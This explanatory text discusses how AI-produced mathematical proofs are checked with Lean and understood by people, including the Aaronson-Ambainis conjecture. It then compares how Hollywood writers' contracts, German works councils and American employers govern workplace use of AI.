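A paper could come with code even though Lean had not checked its main result. For about 38 of 290 theorems, or 13 percent, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proved only a corollary, though that was already an impressive result. Treating the whole paper as checked would be like gauging the threaded hole and passing the pin unmeasured. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything.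 Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had yet done them systematically.

Running the checker can also take more computing power than an individual mathematician has. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone without such a machine has to trust someone else's report that the check succeeded.

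The written proofs were often a poor guide to the ideas behind them. One manuscript, which had a Lean certificate, proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one of the paper's central constructions achieved, and the model assembled an answer from claims all over the paper. Aaronson (2026) reported her messages in *The Mathocalypse* and wrote, the day after the release, that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

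The papers' lack of clarity was not simply a limit of the technology. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on another reader's comment that someone had asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games paper and got one. The reader wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group before the release, and it promised better explanations in future and money for workshops on understanding AI's results. But the company decided when the papers were ready to publish, and other people had to do much of the work of understanding them.

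Lean also cannot check whether a proof gives proper credit for the ideas it uses. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted the mathematician Fournier-Facio, who wanted OpenAI to meet the same academic standards as other researchers. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and already met those standards.

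### A proof that people also read

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. It says that unless the value hardly varies, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. How small that influence can be depends on the polynomial's degree, but not on how many variables there are. The influence of a variable is the change in the polynomial's value when the variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

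f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and not at all when x₂ is 0, so its influence is (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02.

The conjecture matters because a polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about its input. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential bit, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

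Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. PSI shared the proof with Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. They finished their own account of the proof the day after PSI's announcement. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into four main steps and connects each to earlier research. It proves a weaker numerical bound than the original to make the ideas clearer. The researchers used Anthropic's public models while working to understand PSI's proof.

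In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he had not yet understood the proof himself, but he gave the Lean certificate and the experts who had gone through the proof and understood it as two reasons for believing it. The combination is stronger than either alone. Lean checks every step, whereas a person might skip one that looks familiar. The experts would probably notice if the formal theorem were not the one Aaronson and Ambainis had in mind, and they can explain to other people why the theorem is true. Aaronson had good reason to want both, because in 2019 he had written about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

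### What is left to learn

Moshkovitz thought mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them test and carry out those ideas. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, already uses Lean and AI to check and improve his own research, and has published instructions so that other mathematicians can do the same. In the predictions that theHigherGeometer passed on, people will have the slower job of reading the AI's proofs, correcting them where necessary, and writing versions that enlighten the reader.

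Other mathematicians worry more about what the profession will do with this code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe a team that was formalizing a result about packing spheres when the company Math, Inc. produced its own version with AI. The team tried to clean it up, found it more trouble than it was worth, and went back to writing a better version, still with a lot of help from AI. The seven mathematicians support formalizing all of mathematics if people do it well, but they fear that a rushed effort could discourage good research. They say some of their closest colleagues strongly oppose using AI for large-scale formalization.

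Part of this disagreement is about the value of certainty without understanding. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the 13 million lines of code added little to what mathematicians knew about it. For other results, certainty is valuable even when the proof is ugly. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally check every result their work relies on. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but human readers had missed them.

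Training students is a harder problem. Aaronson said he was both proud and sorry that some graduate students had built their whole research programs around the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Work on special cases of the conjecture could give a student a publishable result and years of practice, and it helped prepare Blanc and his colleagues to read the full proof. If AI solves the manageable problems first, supervisors could instead ask students to explain an AI's proof or to solve a known problem without help. Universities would then have to reward work that proves nothing new. Blanc and his colleagues did not intend to publish their account in a journal or at a conference, where young researchers usually earn their reputations.

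Students could learn well from Lean, because it shows them exactly which step failed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and learned more. A mathematics student might similarly learn a lot from working out why Lean rejected a proof, but probably much less if an AI corrected the step before the student had thought about it.

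## Contracts and laws on who decides how AI is used

Jarred Sumner could decide how to use AI on Bun, but most people who work with AI have an employer who sets the rules. A contract or a law can give employees a say in those rules. In the 1980s, American machinists' unions asked for a say over numerical control and mostly got advance notice. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the Hollywood screenwriters' union, has won more than advance notice on AI.

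### What the writers asked for

Studios pay much less for revising a script than for writing one. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), writers feared that studios would generate drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them. Younger writers also worried about their careers, including Tolli, who told Brookings he was afraid AI would destroy the ladder he had been climbing.

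The Guild first proposed a near ban. Under its proposal, AI could not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and nobody could train AI on scripts covered by the union's contract. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about new technology, Literary Hub reports. According to Fortune (2023), they thought it was too early to set terms and preferred to wait until the next negotiations in 2026.

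The studios had a point that rules for such a new product might not make sense for long, since ChatGPT was only five months old when the writers went on strike on May 2, 2023. But waiting would have let the studios establish their own practices for three years before the writers could bargain over them. According to an opinion piece in DT Next, studios could have used that time to encourage writers to work faster with AI for no extra pay, or to bypass them altogether.

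During the 148-day strike, the studios conceded that AI is not a writer, 404 Media reported in *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer*.

### Article 72

Article 72 of the agreement published by the WGA (2023) contains the terms on AI. Paragraph A defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, and distinguishes it from "traditional AI", such as visual effects software. Under paragraph B, nothing that either kind of AI writes counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns a writer pay and credit.

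Paragraph C covers the situation the writers feared most, in which a studio gives a writer an AI draft and asks for a script based on it. The studio must tell the writer that AI produced the draft and pay the writer as if the draft did not exist. The draft cannot reduce the writer's credit or take away "separated rights", which the first writer of an original story keeps and which can bring in money from sequels or publication.

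Suppose, using invented figures, that the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. A writer who turns an AI screenplay into a usable one must get at least $100,000, plus an extra payment that the contract sets for writers who start without assigned material. If the studio hires a second writer to revise that version, it can pay that writer the $40,000 rate. Without paragraph C, the studio might have paid both writers for rewrites and spent $80,000 instead of more than $140,000.

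By Babbage's reasoning, a studio with a cheap AI draft would want to pay only for revision. Paragraph C lets the studio divide the work this way but removes most of the saving.

The pay rules apply only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise used commercially. A studio could therefore have posted an AI story online and then treated it as an existing source, so the companies also promised not to publish AI material to evade the rules.

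Under paragraph E, a company cannot make a writer use ChatGPT or a similar program to write a script. It can require the writer to use software that does not produce text, such as a plagiarism detector. It can also give the writer something ChatGPT wrote, so the right to refuse does not extend to the program's output.

Writers also face limits on using AI. Paragraph D requires them to get the company's consent and follow its policies, and the company can reject any use that might endanger its copyright. If the company consents, the script counts as the writer's own work, at full pay.

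Article 72 does not expressly require a studio to hire a writer. Copyright law gives studios a separate reason to hire one, because American courts have held that a work needs a human author to qualify for protection. The two sides also left open whether studios may train AI on scripts they own, and paragraph F reserves everyone's legal rights on that question. Paragraph G lets the Guild call each company to a meeting at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses AI.

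### What changed in 2026

More than 97 percent of the Guild members who voted approved an agenda for the 2026 talks that included expanding the AI protections, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI*. By then the main worry was licensing. Disney had made a deal to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and its video generator Sora. In *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations*, Davies quotes John August, a co-chair of the Guild's negotiating committee, as saying that writers "are owed money" when companies use their work to produce something with AI. Writers are already paid when studios reuse their work, for example in reruns, and August argued that the same principle should apply to AI.

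The writers did not get that payment. The WGA (2026) contract text changes only paragraph G. A company must now notify the Guild in writing if an outside firm pays it for the right to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on writers' material. If the Guild asks, the company must also meet with it to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The duty does not apply if the company trains its own system, licenses the scripts to an affiliate or gives them away.

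The Guild had other priorities because its members had less work and their health fund was running short of money. The WGA (2026) projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to the fund. The agreement runs for four years, until May 1, 2030. In 2023 the studios had warned against setting rules too early, and writers may now find that a rule about licensing does not cover what studios do with AI in 2029.

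Other unions won different terms. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the actors obtained a bargaining process for when a producer wants a synthetic performer in a human role. The directors got authority over AI-generated footage and an employer-funded training program.

### How the clauses have worked

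The Guild's magazine, Written By, reported in 2025 that the union had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that any was generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. August said in March 2026 that the protections "have held up", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*.

These statements come from the organization that negotiated the clauses, but the Guild would also have had good reason to publicize a violation. A bigger weakness is that the Guild depends on what studios disclose and what members notice. A producer could pass off an AI draft as a person's work and pay the writer for a rewrite. Since May 2026, the minimum for replacing substantially all of an existing high-budget screenplay has been $57,500, so a studio could save money by hiding where a script came from. A writer might have trouble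 proving it.

If the Guild is right that studios have not assigned AI drafts, nobody has yet tested the pay rules in practice. Paragraph C may have deterred the studios. They may also have found the drafts poor or worried about copyright, and in that case they would have done the same without the contract.

The meetings have been less frequent than the contract allows. WGA East, the union's eastern branch, wrote that it had met the companies once a year, which is how often the studios had offered to meet before the strike. There are also new uses of AI that Article 72 does not mention. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* advises writers to refuse if a studio asks to have AI transcribe a pitch meeting, because the transcript would give the studio written material for free.

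The clauses protect the fee for a job but not the number of jobs. WGA employment figures show pressure on writers as the industry shrank, and fewer people could get onto Tolli's career ladder. The ladder still existed, since series kept hiring at all levels after the strike, including for at least 380 junior positions after the 2023–24 season.

### Works councils in Germany

German employees can get a say over AI without striking, through works councils, which also encouraged some machine shops to keep skilled workers on CNC machines. Under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court has long read this to include any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Office AI often records who used it and when, so an employer can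 need the council's consent to introduce it even for other purposes.

If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A council can therefore delay an AI system and bargain over the conditions, such as a ban on using the records in performance reviews, but it cannot block the system forever.

In 2021 the German parliament added rules about AI. Employers must tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in working methods, and must discuss the effects on employees with it. A council that has to assess an AI system no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides must still agree on the person and the cost. Guidelines for hiring and transfers need the council's consent even when AI has drawn them up.

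A case in Hamburg shows a limit to these rights. A medical technology company let its employees use ChatGPT through a web browser with their private accounts, and issued guidelines for its use. The works council asked the Hamburg Labor Court to stop the company from allowing this without the council's consent. The court refused in January 2024. The company could not see what employees did in their private accounts, so it could not use ChatGPT to monitor them, and an earlier agreement covered the browser. The court treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer can give without the council's consent.

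The council's strongest right therefore depends on what the employer can see, even if the effect on the job is the same. A translator might spend all day correcting ChatGPT's drafts through either a business account or a private one. The company would normally need the council's consent to provide business accounts if it could look up how often each person used them. It would not need consent for private accounts, although these may be worse for confidentiality. Employees must also elect a council before they have any of these rights, and fewer than half of employees in German private companies have one.

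### Offices where the employer decides alone

About 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Employers can fire most of the others for refusing to use a tool, although federal labor law protects employees who object together.

Some employers now require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use it. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in an interview that August that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had then fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

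Other companies track how often employees use AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and would consider their use of AI when deciding on promotions. Staff in 12 European countries were exempt. These examples come from prominent companies whose leaders wanted to be seen adopting AI, so they do not show how common such rules are.

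Lütke argued that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot. He may be right, and an employee who tried a weak chatbot in 2023 could easily underestimate the agents of 2026. But log-ins are a poor measure of learning or output. A consultant can open an AI tool every Monday just to be counted, much as operators at Lynn inflated their tape time. Heavy use can also signal trouble, as it did for the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who kept asking AI to fix their code.

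Management usually decides how AI is used, even where no rule gives it that power. In newsrooms, according to Columbia Journalism Review, these decisions often come from the top and may not fit what the staff need.

### Authority, errors and gains

The table compares how the three arrangements usually work.

| | Film and TV writers under the WGA contract | German company with a works council | American office without a union |
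|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tool | Writer, with the company's consent | Employer, with the council's consent if the tool can monitor staff | Employer |
| Who may refuse it | Writer, if it generates script text | Council, until the committee decides; rarely one employee | Only those the employer excuses |
| Who may override its output | Writer, but the company decides what to film | Depends on the employer's rules or its agreement with the council | Depends on the employer's rules |
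| Who answers for errors | Article 72 does not settle this | Employer to customers; courts limit what a careless employee must repay | Employer to customers; the employee may lose the job |
| Who shares the gains | Writer keeps the full fee; no guaranteed share of AI licenses | Employees, if they bargain for it | Employer decides |

Professionals can also be held personally responsible for their errors. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Those lawyers had chosen to use ChatGPT, but a lawyer whose firm required it would still owe the court an accurate brief and would need enough time to check every case. An employer that requires staff to use AI and also to work faster can leave them responsible for mistakes they had no time to find.

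Employers have good reasons to want to choose the tools themselves. They have to keep clients' information confidential, and they pay for the software and usually for the damage when it fails. They can also change a policy in a week, whereas the writers' contract will last four years. Customers may be worse off if employees can refuse a tool that works. For example, AI helped doctors at American veterans' hospitals find more adenomas, and a doctor's dislike of the software would be a weak reason to withhold it from patients.

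That argument supports the hospital's right to buy the system, but not making doctors accept whatever the AI marks, since the doctor can see when it has marked a bubble. People who do the work often know best where a tool fails, as the carmaker's machinists did with new programs. Mike Ananny and Jake Karr, whose research Columbia Journalism Review describes, argue that media unions do more than defend jobs when they bargain over AI. Journalists also explain what their work requires, which managers may not know when they buy the software.

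The workers' claim to a share of the gains is separate, because an employer could consult its staff about every tool and still keep all the savings. DT Next compares the writers' deal with the bargaining of the American mine workers' union under John L. Lewis. The union encouraged mechanization in large mines and won part of the returns for miners and retirees. The writers have protected their fee for each script, but a studio that needs fewer scripts or licenses its old ones to an AI company does not yet have to share the gains.
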